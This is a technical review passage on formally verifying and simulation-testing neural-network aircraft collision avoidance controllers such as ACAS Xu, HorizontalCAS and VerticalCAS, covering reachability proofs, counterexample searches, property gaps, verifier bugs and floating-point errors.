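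They first assumed that the pilot responds to each advisory with one exact acceleration, such as 12.2 ft/s² for an ordinary climb. They then let the acceleration differ from that value by up to $\delta$ in either direction, and increased $\delta$ until the proof failed.

| $\delta$ (ft/s²) | Minimum vertical separation when $\tau$ reaches zero | Minimum after the set stops changing | Proved safe |
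|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | 530 ft | yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | 510 ft | yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | 420 ft | yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | 420 ft | yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | – | no |

With $\delta = 0$, the set stopped changing 29 seconds after $\tau$ reached zero. With $\delta = 5$, the allowed accelerations for an ordinary climb run from 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s². This contains the range of 8.33 to 16.2 ft/s² that the designers assumed for that advisory when they computed the table.

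In other respects the proof covers a narrower range of movements than the table's design. When the advisory is clear of conflict, the proof assumes the ownship accelerates at no more than 8 ft/s² up or down, compared with 10.7 ft/s² in the design. It also assumes the intruder stays level, although the design includes changes in the intruder's vertical speed. Julian and Kochenderfer expected to need tighter limits, because the table weights unlikely movements by their probability, while a proof has to rule out an NMAC after even the least likely movement the model allows.

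HorizontalCAS was harder to analyse because the distance and direction between two aircraft change in a complicated way when one turns, which made the bounds too loose. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore trained networks that take the intruder's position as $x$ and $y$ coordinates. The analysis used 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours.

With the ownship at 200 ft/s, the intruder at 185 ft/s, exact turn rates and an intruder that flies straight, the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 ft apart. The set stopped changing 115 seconds after the aircraft lost vertical separation. But when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the turn rates to vary slightly, the set reached an NMAC. They computed a new table with a smaller penalty for alerting and trained new networks on it. The proof then held when both aircraft's turn rates varied by up to 0.2 degrees per second from their nominal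 values. However, the new networks alert more often, which could make pilots less willing to follow the alerts.

The same method can show where the network's decisions affect safety. Julian and Kochenderfer could still prove the system safe when encounters began with the intruder anywhere outside a circle of radius 6,800 ft, centred 4,800 ft in front of the ownship. The proof failed with a circle of radius 6,000 ft centred 4,000 ft ahead. The larger circle takes up less than 2% of the area within HorizontalCAS's 50,000 ft range. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest using coarser cells in regions that don't affect safety to speed up the analysis.

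### Where the proofs failed

To model a three-second delay in the pilot's response in VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer let the aircraft follow any of the last three advisories, and many near midair collisions became reachable. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. Once the ownship has climbed past the intruder, the network may reverse its advisory to a climb just as the pilot begins to descend. They added a rule that prevents a second reversal, and the proof then succeeded with exact accelerations.

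Julian and Kochenderfer also tested HorizontalCAS with errors of up to 5% in the intruder's measured position, or 250 ft at a distance of 5,000 ft. They used larger cells to represent this uncertainty, and ReluVal took about a hundred times as long to process them. The proof failed because many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn regardless of the previous advisory, so the analysis could not rule out endless reversals. They propose penalising or limiting reversals here too, but report no successful proof with position errors.

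The proof also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute this to the approximation, which let the intruder get closer than it really could. Refining the approximation would not help against an intruder that is at least as fast and manoeuvrable as the ownship and free to pursue it, because such an intruder can actually force an NMAC.

### Wrong advisories in a provably safe system

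Irfan and colleagues analysed the networks of their ACAS sXu prototype for small drones both one advisory at a time and in closed loop. For the first analysis, they grouped neighbouring table entries with the same advisory into boxes, leaving out the boundaries where the advisory changes. They then measured how much of each box the network gave the correct advisory for. In a random sample of 36,375 boxes, the median network score was 99.66% and the lowest was 67.03%. All 45 networks they tested gave some wrong advisories.

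The closed-loop analysis still proved the system safe for an ownship flying at 186 ft/s and an intruder at 142 ft/s. Whether an advisory is correct therefore doesn't determine whether the aircraft collide. An analysis with 6.86 million cells had been inconclusive because its approximation introduced near mid-air collisions (NMACs) that the controller doesn't cause. With 34.6 million cells, the analysis proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,000 ft apart.

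Irfan and colleagues repeated the analysis with the original table. The table below gives the horizontal separation they could guarantee when the aircraft reach the same altitude.

| Allowed deviation in turn rate | Network | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 0°/s | 1,000 ft | 781 ft |
| 0.1°/s | 819 ft | 410 ft |
| 0.2°/s | 475 ft | 280 ft |

At 0.1 degrees per second, the network is provably safe and the table is not. For encounters that begin at the same altitude, the proof for the network holds up to 0.5 degrees per second, the largest value Irfan and colleagues tried, and the proof for the table holds up to 0.3. They take these results as a sign that the network does not degrade safety. But the figures are minimum guarantees, and the approximation may be looser for the table, so the results do not show that the network would keep aircraft further apart.

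Both this study and the HorizontalCAS study list the strong turn in the proof as 3.5 degrees per second, although the advisory is for a turn of 3 degrees per second. If they used the listed value, a deviation of 0.2 covers turns from 3.3 to 3.7 degrees per second, which excludes an aircraft that turns exactly as advised.

### Between the one-second steps

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), Clavière, Asselin and colleagues point out that Julian and Kochenderfer's method checks the aircraft only once per second. An NMAC could in principle begin and end between two checks.

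For most of the results, this gap is too small to matter. The HorizontalCAS aircraft approach each other at no more than 385 ft/s, so if they are at least 1,046 ft apart at two consecutive checks, they cannot come closer than about 1,028 ft in between. In VerticalCAS, the separation could dip about 2 ft below its value at the checks while the ownship reverses its vertical direction. This casts doubt on the 101 ft result at $\delta = 5$, but not on the 113 ft result at $\delta = 4$.

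Clavière and colleagues computed bounds that contain the whole path between checks, and considered only states that an encounter can reach. They applied this method to the five ACAS Xu networks for aircraft at the same altitude. The intruder appears 8,000 ft away and flies straight at 600 ft/s, while the ownship flies at 700 ft/s. Each advisory takes effect one second after the network receives its inputs. They divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 small sets and subdivided those they could not prove safe.

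After about 12 days of computation, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states. The share was about 75% when the intruder approached from the front left or front right, and between 85% and 100% when it approached from other directions. Whether the system is safe for the other 9.7% is undecided.

Some of those encounters may be impossible to resolve. At these speeds, aircraft flying straight at each other meet about six seconds after detection. A strong turn that begins one second after detection moves the ownship less than 500 ft sideways by then, so no turn advisory can prevent an NMAC.

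Clavière and colleagues suggest that a monitor could switch to a more robust controller when an encounter begins in a state from which safety has not been proved. Someone would first have to build that controller and show that it does better in those states.

### Starting with a safe set

Reachability analysis finds an invariant set by following encounters forward until no new states appear. Engineers can also derive a safe set from the equations of motion and then check each of the network's decisions against it.

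Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, classify states by whether the ownship can still avoid the intruder. In a "safeable" state, it can do so whatever it chooses now. In a "critical" state, it can do so only if it chooses suitably now. In an "unsafe" state, no choice guarantees safety. If the controller chooses suitably in every critical state, an encounter that begins in a safeable or critical state never becomes unsafe.

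With this method, showing that every single decision is suitable does prove safety within the model, because the definition of a suitable decision already accounts for how both aircraft will move. The method also reduces the number of cases to check. Genin and colleagues tried it on a toy system, a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons that they had trained to keep an aircraft away from an intruder trying to intercept it. Of 23.2 million cubes, only 185,000 were critical. They proved 21,400 of these safe, and over 90% of the remaining critical cubes contained a counterexample.

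In a random sample of encounters, only 9.9% visited a critical cube. In the rest, the network would have avoided the intruder even if it had chosen poorly at any single step. This controller could therefore score well on a random test even though it fails in most of the states where its choice matters.

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) applied the same principle to vertical collision avoidance networks. They took the safe set that Jeannin and colleagues had derived for ACAS X and automatically converted it into conditions on the network's advisories. These conditions contain products of variables, such as speed multiplied by time, which standard verifiers cannot handle. Their tool bounds these products with linear expressions and sends the simplified problems to the verifier nnenum. It then checks every potential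 counterexample against the exact formula and discards those caused by the approximation. The method is therefore sound and complete.

The analysis covered eight networks, one for each previous advisory other than clear of conflict, with the intruder in level flight and 6 to 40 seconds from a possible NMAC. The networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe with no time limit. The other six were unsafe, and the tool listed between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions for each. In one example, the system first tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, then to descend at the same rate. An NMAC follows six seconds later. The full analysis took at most five and a half hours per network.

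These findings don't contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS, because the networks and starting conditions differ. The networks here have six hidden layers of 45 neurons instead of five of 25. Julian and Kochenderfer start with intruders at the edge of the sensors' range, so a network that acts early may avoid the hardest situations. Teuber and colleagues include every state in the safe set, even those the network would have prevented. This harsher test matters if the sensors detect an intruder late or a second intruder forces the ownship closer to the first.

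Later advisories might resolve some of these counterexamples, as with those that Jeannin and colleagues found in the table. But Teuber and colleagues follow Jeannin and colleagues in ignoring clear-of-conflict advisories, so their proofs for the two safe networks do not rule out an NMAC that happens because the network failed to alert the pilot. Teuber and colleagues also found counterexamples for those two networks when the intruder climbs or descends.

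### How far closed-loop proofs reach

In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues devised ten closed-loop test cases for the five ACAS Xu networks that handle aircraft at the same altitude. Unlike the ten open-loop properties, these cases all involve aircraft on a collision course. The speeds and headings are fixed, but the ownship may start anywhere in a box 10,000 ft by 400 ft. The network runs every two seconds.

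Both tools compared, nnenum and NNV, proved all ten cases safe. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per case and NNV took 140,819 seconds, or about 39 hours. The paper's conclusion puts the difference at about four orders of magnitude, but these times differ by a factor of about 800. Part of nnenum's speed advantage comes from simulating the motion numerically and approximating it as linear. The study gives no bound on the error of that approximation, so nnenum's results may be less rigorous than NNV's.

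In two of the cases, the tools' models of the aircraft diverged enough to produce different advisories and flight paths. When a faster intruder approached from behind, the ownship's sideways position differed by 243 ft on average. Both results were still safe, because the aircraft stayed well over 500 ft apart.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues did not intend the ten cases to cover the whole operating range. In nine of them, the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction. In Stony Brook University's *Verifying Neural Networks to Avoid Air-to-Air Collisions*, Stanley Bak, who took part in the study and developed nnenum, calls the study "both a positive result and a negative result" because it also showed how hard the approach is to scale.

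In 2026, researchers were still studying narrower questions about these controllers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) tests the ACAS Xu networks on the same ten open-loop properties as before. Christensen and colleagues guarantee agreement with a table, but not separation between aircraft. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) examines whether data represent the operating conditions of HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. It sets the intruder's vertical speed to zero, as earlier work did.

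The full closed-loop problem for ACAS Xu would cover every combination of speeds and headings in the networks' operating range. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed a series of easier problems leading up to it, which they believed was beyond the tools of the time. They also simulated a million random encounters from the full range. The simulations assumed that both aircraft were at the same altitude, the intruder flew straight, the sensors were perfect and compliance with advisories was instant. About eight of the million encounters ended in a collision. The full safety property is therefore false for those networks even under these favourable assumptions, so better tools could not prove it.

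## Simulation and verification applied to the same controller

The full safety property was already known to be false when Sheikhi and Bak counted collisions in 2023. A year earlier, Bak and Tran had tried to prove it for the ACAS Xu prototype networks and found collisions instead. They then simulated 300 million random encounters under the same assumptions, so their results allow a direct comparison of verification and simulation.

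### Rounding the state and working backwards

Bak and Tran's method first adds state quantisation to the controller, which means that the system rounds the intruder's relative position, the ownship's heading and both speeds to a grid each time before the network runs. The aircraft still move continuously, but the network can receive only finitely many inputs. An analyst can run the network on each input that matters, so the method needs no verifier such as Reluplex and works for networks of any size or type.

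The search then uses backward reachability, which starts from the collisions and works out how an encounter could have led to them:

1. Divide all the collision states (less than 500 ft apart, with no vertical separation) into small sets.
2. For each set and each advisory that could have been in force, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the network on every grid state that overlaps this earlier set, once for each possible previous advisory.
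4. Discard the grid states where the network gives a different advisory, because the aircraft could not have reached the collision that way.
5. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart in any remaining state, the encounter could have begun there, and the search has found a complete path to a collision. Otherwise, go back another second and repeat.

Suppose the intruder is 0 to 500 ft straight ahead and the aircraft are closing at 1,000 ft/s without turning. One second earlier, it was 1,000 to 1,500 ft ahead. With a 500 ft grid, the system rounds every distance in that range to 1,250 ft, so running the network once shows what it would have advised. If it advises a turn, the aircraft cannot have reached the closer range by flying straight. If it advises clear of conflict, the search goes back another second, to 2,000 to 2,500 ft. If the search rules out every path to an unsafe state in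 this way, the rounded system is safe for encounters of any length.

Step 2 is exact. If the state $s$ describes each aircraft by its position and its velocity in two directions, one second of flight under advisory $a$ multiplies it by a fixed matrix $A_a$. Going back a second uses the inverse:

$$s_{t+1} = A_a\, s_t, \qquad s_t = A_a^{-1} s_{t+1}$$

Forward methods like the one used for HorizontalCAS can report a collision that exists only in the approximation. Here, the rounded system could follow any path the search finds.

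The original controller does not round its inputs, so it might behave differently from the rounded system. Bak and Tran therefore take a point from the middle of each unsafe starting set and simulate the encounter from there with the original networks. If it ends in a collision, they have a real counterexample. If not, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one, but a safety proof for the rounded system does not carry over to the original.

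All of this assumes perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories, exact turn rates, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. These assumptions favour the controller, so sensor noise, a slow pilot or a hostile intruder cannot explain a collision found under them.

### The collisions

For the first attempt, Bak and Tran used steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. Four squares cover the collision circle, and there are 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 of heading and five previous advisories. The aircraft may also be level with each other or losing vertical separation as they fly, which doubles the total:

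$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200$$

On a machine with 128 virtual processors, the search usually took less than a minute to find a path to a collision that also occurred with the original networks. Bak and Tran published four such encounters in full, including some from later searches over narrower speed ranges. The last column of the table below is a straight-line calculation from each encounter's starting positions and speeds.

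| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Separation at the NMAC | Separation if neither aircraft had turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn ordered as soon as the intruder is in range | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 309.3 ft | 493 ft |
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 253.5 ft | 4,260 ft |
| Fast ownship, vertical separation closing | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 498.5 ft | 56,100 ft |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 470.9 ft | 75 ft |

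In the tail chase, the intruder approaches from behind, but the ownship has already cleared its path. The network commands a weak right turn while the intruder is still 54,540 ft away. Over the next 54 seconds, the ownship turns through almost 90 degrees and into the intruder's path. A controller can induce collisions like this one and still have a good risk ratio.

The system also caused the violation in the fast-ownship case. If neither aircraft had turned, they would have passed about 4,700 ft apart after 39 seconds, while still vertically separated. By the time they lost vertical separation 36 seconds later, they would have been more than 10 miles apart. Instead, the network kept turning the ownship right until the two aircraft were flying almost side by side. The violation was marginal, because the aircraft were only 1.5 ft inside the 500 ft limit and already moving apart.

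In the other two encounters, the system failed to prevent an NMAC that would also have happened without it. Bak and Tran suggest that the encounter at the edge of the system's range might require a longer range, so that the turn can start earlier. But the network had about 50 seconds to act, and a strong left turn for ten seconds followed by straight flight would have kept the aircraft about 1,600 ft apart under the same assumptions. The network instead commanded a right turn and kept the aircraft turning throughout the encounter.

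The slow-intruder case points to a design fault in the network's input. The network receives the intruder's direction as an angle from -180 to 180 degrees, so an intruder directly behind the ownship is at both ends of the scale. As the intruder passed behind the ownship, the input jumped from -179.29 to 179.39 degrees, although the geometry had barely changed. The advisory switched from weak left to strong right, and an NMAC followed 16 seconds later. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause. Giving the network the intruder's position as $x$ and $y$ coordinates, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for HorizontalCAS, removes the jump.

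### The restricted proof

Many of the unsafe encounters involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore tried to prove safety for ownships flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, while still allowing every heading and intruder speed. They halved the position and speed steps to 250 ft and 50 ft/s, which gave about 3.7 million starting sets. The proof succeeded in about 32 minutes.

It did not extend much further. For speeds of 950 to 1,000 ft/s, the rounded system was unsafe, and a finer grid led to the counterexample at 964.1 ft/s. Restricting only the intruder to low speeds also failed, because of the encounter at 390.1 ft/s.

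The proved range is 18% of the ownship speeds that the networks accept, but it has little practical value because almost all of it lies above the later ACAS Xu standard's limit of about 1,013 ft/s. The same limit weakens three of the four counterexamples, where the intruder flies at 1,100 ft/s or more. In the fourth, the slow-intruder case, both aircraft are within the standard's limits.

Like the HorizontalCAS proof, this one checks for collisions only once a second. The gap matters more at these speeds, because two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 ft/s each would cross the 1,000 ft-wide collision circle in 0.42 seconds. The search covers a continuous range of starting positions, so it would probably catch a nearly identical encounter with slightly different timing. An undetected collision is therefore less likely, but still possible.

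Rounding the intruder's position to the centre of a 250 ft square can shift it by up to 177 ft. At long range this hardly affects the intruder's direction, but close to the ownship it can change the advisory. Bak and Tran propose building the rounding into the aircraft's software, which they expect to make the controller perform slightly worse. The proof would then hold for the installed controller, though still only under the assumptions about motion and timing.

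Proofs take much less computation when the inputs are rounded. With both aircraft at the fixed speeds from the HorizontalCAS study, Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 60.6 seconds, or at most about 2.2 processor-hours on 128 virtual processors. Julian and Kochenderfer needed 227 processor-hours for smaller networks. However, the HorizontalCAS proof applies to networks with unrounded inputs, and a version of it allows for small variations in the turn rate.

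### What random simulation found

Bak and Tran then checked whether simulation would have found the same failures. They drew speeds and directions uniformly from the full operating range, started the intruder just outside the system's range, and kept the favourable assumptions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the aircraft level, and another 100 with vertical separation decreasing.

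| | Level | Vertical separation closing |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Collision rate | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 21 million |
| Chance that a batch has no collisions | 4 in 100 million | 93% |
| Fastest ownship in a simulated collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found backwards | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

Collisions are rarer in the second case because the aircraft must also be within 500 ft of each other when vertical separation runs out. If an average batch contains 0.07 collisions, the chance of a batch with none is

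$$e^{-0.07} \approx 0.93$$

The average is uncertain because it comes from only about seven collisions in 150 million encounters, but the chance is high for any plausible value.

A tester who ran one such batch would therefore probably see no collisions, even though the controller can steer an aircraft into one. This happened in 2023, when Sheikhi and Bak ran a million encounters with vertical separation closing, varied every input, and recorded no collisions. The $3/n$ bound on the collision rate for a batch without collisions still holds, since the rate Bak and Tran measured is about 40 times lower, but such a batch does not show that the controller has no faults.

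Bak and Tran describe the level collisions as mostly involving slow intruders and fast ownships, but their figures show the opposite, with intruders averaging 997.8 ft/s and ownships 133.4 ft/s. One of the figures must also be wrong, because they give the intruders' speeds in these collisions a minimum of 927.6 ft/s and a standard deviation of 147.5. With that minimum, that average and a maximum of 1,200 ft/s, the standard deviation cannot exceed 119. The claim that simulation missed collisions with much slower intruders may well be right, but the size of the speed difference is uncertain.

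### Judging the comparison

For level encounters, a single batch of simulations was almost certain to reveal that the system was unsafe. It also measured how often collisions occur, which the backward search does not. The original tests could not show that the controller itself was at fault in these encounters, because their sensors were noisy. The backward search shows this, but so do Bak and Tran's own simulations, which had perfect sensors.

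Verification's clearest advantage was in finding collisions at unusual speeds, especially with vertical separation closing. Uniform random sampling is a weak competitor, though, since testers can also concentrate on the conditions where they have already seen failures. In one of their benchmarks, Sheikhi and Bak fixed the ownship at 111 ft/s and the intruder at 1,019 ft/s on one heading, and varied only the intruder's starting position. About 0.23% of these encounters ended in a collision, roughly 290 times the rate when every input varied. (The caption calls these figures collisions per million, but only percentages fit Bak and Tran's results.)

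But testers who concentrated on slow ownships and fast intruders would have been less likely to find the collision at 964.1 ft/s. The backward search found it without assuming which speeds were dangerous. Bak and Tran did not compare their method with adaptive stress testing, which might also have found the collision.

The simulations could not have supplied the proof for fast ownships. None of the 300 million encounters produced a collision with an ownship flying faster than 452.3 ft/s, so in the simulations alone, speeds of 950 to 1,000 ft/s look as safe as speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. Only the backward search distinguished the two ranges, because it found a collision in the lower one and ruled out collisions for the rounded system in the upper one.

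Neither of Bak and Tran's methods shows how often the networks would fail in service. Uniform sampling makes a slow drone as likely to meet an intruder at 1,100 ft/s as one at 300 ft/s. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, reports the original tests, which drew on a model of real air traffic. These tests used a set of encounters that concentrated on near misses and weighted each encounter by its relative probability. Their NMAC probability of 1.272 in 10,000 was about 11 times Bak and Tran's rate for level encounters. The two rates are compatible because they describe different populations of encounters, and only the original tests included noise.

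The two studies did not test exactly the same networks either. The 1.272 figure is for one large network, not the array of 45. Julian and colleagues later tested an array in 10 million encounters, but its networks were slightly smaller than Bak and Tran's. Bak and Tran's comparison is sound because they applied both methods to the same networks, but the original test results are only for networks similar to the controller they found unsafe.

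Those later simulations also helped the designers improve the array. Its first version had an NMAC probability of 1.846 in 10,000, worse than the 1.472 of the table it imitated. Julian and colleagues traced part of the problem to a penalty that caused sudden jumps in the table's scores, which the networks imitated badly. They removed the penalty before training and added it back to the networks' output, which lowered the probability to 1.564. They then accounted for the adjustments the system makes to the scores in flight, which lowered it further to 1.451. Bak and Tran's counterexamples could guide changes too, but they don't measure whether a change makes the controller safer overall.

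### Later work

Relaxing the assumptions makes the networks look worse. Sheikhi and Bak repeated their level simulations with an intruder that turns steadily instead of flying straight. With every other input varied, the collision rate rose from 0.0008% to between 0.041% and 0.060%, depending on the turn. That is 50 to 75 times higher, even though the intruder was not deliberately pursuing the ownship.

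Bak and Tran narrowed their claim before publication. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) cites their paper as *Closed-loop ACAS Xu NNCS is unsafe* (NNCS stands for neural network control system), a title that could suggest ACAS Xu itself is unsafe. The final title refers only to a neural compression of an early prototype. Bak and Tran did not analyse the lookup tables, so their results do not show whether the networks introduced these faults or copied them from the tables.

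The same method could help answer that question. Boniol and colleagues report that the ACAS Xu system already rounds each state to the nearest grid point before looking up the advisory in its tables. A backward search could therefore analyse the table-based controller without introducing a rounding approximation. Even replaying the published counterexamples with the tables in place of the networks would show whether the tables avoid those particular collisions.

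The method's main limit is the number of inputs. Each additional input with 100 grid values multiplies the number of grid states by 100. The backward search skips most of these states, but it still slows down as inputs are added. Sheikhi and Bak warn that quantisation may not suit controllers with more inputs. *CAREER* (Bak, 2024) describes a project that began in August 2023 and aims to make quantisation practical for controllers with only a few inputs.

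## What a proof takes for granted

Bak and Tran proved the ACAS Xu prototype safe for very fast ownships, but only if the controller rounds its inputs, the intruder flies straight and the pilot obeys at once. Other proofs about these controllers depend on similar conditions. They also assume that somebody chose the right property and that the program reporting the proof made no mistake, and these assumptions are easier to overlook.

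### Wrong or incomplete properties

A device could ignore its inputs and always assign a cost of 0 to strong right, 10 to clear of conflict and 20 to each of the other three advisories. It would satisfy the first five of the ten ACAS Xu properties, because properties 1 and 2 only limit the cost of clear of conflict, properties 3 and 4 only forbid that advisory, and property 5 requires strong right. But it would turn the ownship towards an intruder passing on its right. The device violates property 6, which requires clear of conflict when the intruder is far away, but nobody could detect this fault from the first five proofs.

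A closed-loop property such as "the aircraft never come within 500 ft of each other" is much closer to what safety requires, but is also incomplete. It allows a turn towards a mountain or a third aircraft. It also sets no limit on how often the system alerts the pilot, so the extra alerts from the retrained HorizontalCAS networks do not violate it.

Defenders of verification can reply that people can review a written property and revise it if, like property 2, it forbids acceptable behaviour. The standard behind a test score is harder to see. ACAS Xa's failure rate differed by a factor of about a hundred between two sets of encounters, and a reader who sees only one rate cannot tell what mix of traffic produced it.

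This contrast is easy to exaggerate, because testers also write down what counts as a failure and can publish their encounter model, although thousands of fitted probabilities are harder to review than five ranges and an inequality. Reviewers are also more likely to catch a mistake in a property than to notice that a property is missing. Testing can reveal a missing property, for example when an engineer replaying simulated flights notices a needless turn that no one had thought to forbid.

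### Models of aircraft, pilots and sensors

The closed-loop proofs for HorizontalCAS, VerticalCAS and ACAS Xu all describe a simplified encounter. When Julian and Kochenderfer added a slow pilot to one model and position errors to another, proofs that had succeeded without them failed. None of these proofs includes a second intruder, although real systems have to handle several. In the HorizontalCAS analysis, a second intruder would add two position variables and a heading. Pairing every cell for one intruder with every cell for the other gives

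$$(7.41 \times 10^7)^2 \approx 5.5 \times 10^{15}$$

cells, and the original 74.1 million already took 227 CPU-hours.

Because the assumptions are explicit, the aircraft can check some of them in flight. The table lists what a monitor could compare and where the comparison would be difficult.

| Assumption | What a monitor could compare | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds are within the proved range | measured speeds and the limits | the intruder's speed is only an estimate |
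| The pilot follows the advisory | actual and advised turn rate | a delay shows up only after it has begun |
| The intruder flies straight | its position and a straight-line prediction | a turn looks like sensor error at first |
| Position errors are at most 5% | readings from two different sensors | both may have the same error |
| There is one intruder | the number of tracked aircraft | the sensors may miss an aircraft |

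These difficulties delay detection. Suppose an intruder flying at 185 ft/s starts to turn at 3 degrees per second. After three seconds it is only about 43 ft to the side of its predicted path. If the monitor has to allow for a position error of 250 ft (5% of a 5,000 ft distance), the turn stays within that allowance for about seven seconds. At the closing speeds in the HorizontalCAS study, the aircraft could be almost 2,800 ft closer by then. A tracker that combines successive measurements would detect the turn sooner, but not immediately.

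Once the monitor reports a violation, the proof no longer applies, but the system still has to advise the pilot. It could keep following the network, whose advice would then be supported only by test results. It could switch to the lookup table, but Irfan and colleagues' guarantees for a table were weaker than those for the network. Or it could hand control to the pilot, who would have a few seconds to understand the situation. A monitor therefore adds little safety unless engineers have built a fallback and shown that it works after a late handover.

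Widening the proof's assumptions in advance is better, because fewer events then count as violations. This has limits, since a deliberate turn by the intruder at 3 degrees per second is 15 times the largest variation in the HorizontalCAS proof. Monitors can also collect evidence when no collision threatens, by recording how often ordinary traffic breaks each assumption. Engineers then learn what share of real encounters the proof covers.

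### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a large program and has bugs, like any other. Competitions between verifiers catch some of them. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the organisers of one competition, VNN-COMP, generally do not know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. If it does, the other loses 150 points, whereas a correct answer earns 10. But if no tool finds a counterexample, the reported proof counts as correct. Agreement between several tools is some evidence that a proof is right, but leading tools increasingly use the same methods, so they could share a mistake.

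*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in 2023, the verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported a proof for every problem in one image benchmark, and no competing tool had a counterexample to any of them. The results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

To catch such errors, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks with 206 known counterexamples planted in them. They also trained the networks to behave well at other inputs, so that the quick searches most verifiers run first would not find the planted counterexamples. Any tool that reports a proof for one of these problems must be wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, which has won VNN-COMP repeatedly. A good competition record is therefore not enough to establish that a verifier is sound, although the networks tested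 are classifiers and the results do not show that any published proof about ACAS Xu is false.

### The verified network and the installed one

Even a verifier without bugs may analyse a slightly different network from the one on the aircraft. Most verifiers assume the network calculates with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every operation to a fixed number of significant digits. The final output can therefore depend on the order of the operations.

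Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add up the cost of a weak left turn:

$$100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4$$

The exact total is 102. If the computer adds from left to right, the first step gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Each later step also rounds back to 100, so the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, they come to 2 and the total is 102. Suppose weak right scores 101 and the controller picks the lower score. It then picks weak left with the first order of addition and weak right with the second.

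Real computers keep more digits, but they have the same problem with numbers of very different sizes. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which comes to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of the additions can depend on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs handled at once.

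Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a verifier's conclusions. They ran image classifiers in five standard ways and searched for misclassified images where the verifier had reported that none existed. They found one in about a quarter of their trials.

Szász and colleagues built networks that work normally in one computing environment and misclassify almost everything in another. None of the verifiers they tested caught all of these networks. More exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve this, because the proof would still apply to the network computed exactly, while the aircraft would run it with rounding.

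Someone has to plant that kind of behaviour deliberately, so it is mainly a concern when an untrusted supplier provides the network. In a collision avoidance network that the developers trained themselves, rounding should matter mostly where two advisories have nearly equal scores. Switching from one to the other may do little harm by itself, but a closed-loop proof may have ruled out the second advisory, and the proof would then not cover the path that follows from it.

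One remedy is to prove the property with a margin. Let $f_i(x)$ be the exact score of advisory $i$ and $\hat f_i(x)$ the score that the flight computer calculates, and suppose the two never differ by more than $E$ in the region. If the verifier proves that the best advisory $j$ beats every other advisory $k$ by more than $2E$, then

$$f_k(x) - f_j(x) > 2E \;\Rightarrow\; \hat f_k(x) - \hat f_j(x) > 0$$

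and the flight computer chooses the same advisory. (The scores here are costs, so the lowest wins.) The remedy works only if $E$ is a proven limit. Jia and Rinard warn that a margin chosen because it looks generous guarantees nothing, since some networks magnify rounding errors. The verifier's own calculations have to be sound as well. Margins also leave the boundaries between advisories unproved, because the scores there are too close.

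Another remedy is to fix how the installed network calculates. Szász and colleagues point out that if the order of operations, the precision and the rounding are all known and never change, a verifier can follow the same steps and bound the actual output. This is more realistic for a small network on a dedicated flight computer than for a large classifier on a graphics processor. Jia and Rinard also suggest rounding the values inside the network coarsely enough to remove small numerical errors.

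Designs that round their inputs offer an even simpler solution, which is to test every possible input. Christensen and colleagues' version of HorizontalCAS can receive only 2,151,680 inputs, and each takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, so engineers could run them all in under four minutes. If they did this on the flight computer with the final software, the results would include that system's rounding errors.

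Verifying the network's program code, with its floating-point operations, is much harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how eight general software verifiers performed on 912 such problems. In its basic setting, ESBMC solved 162 correctly, gave no wrong answers, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC solved 371 correctly but gave 121 wrong answers.

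### Proofs that a second program can check

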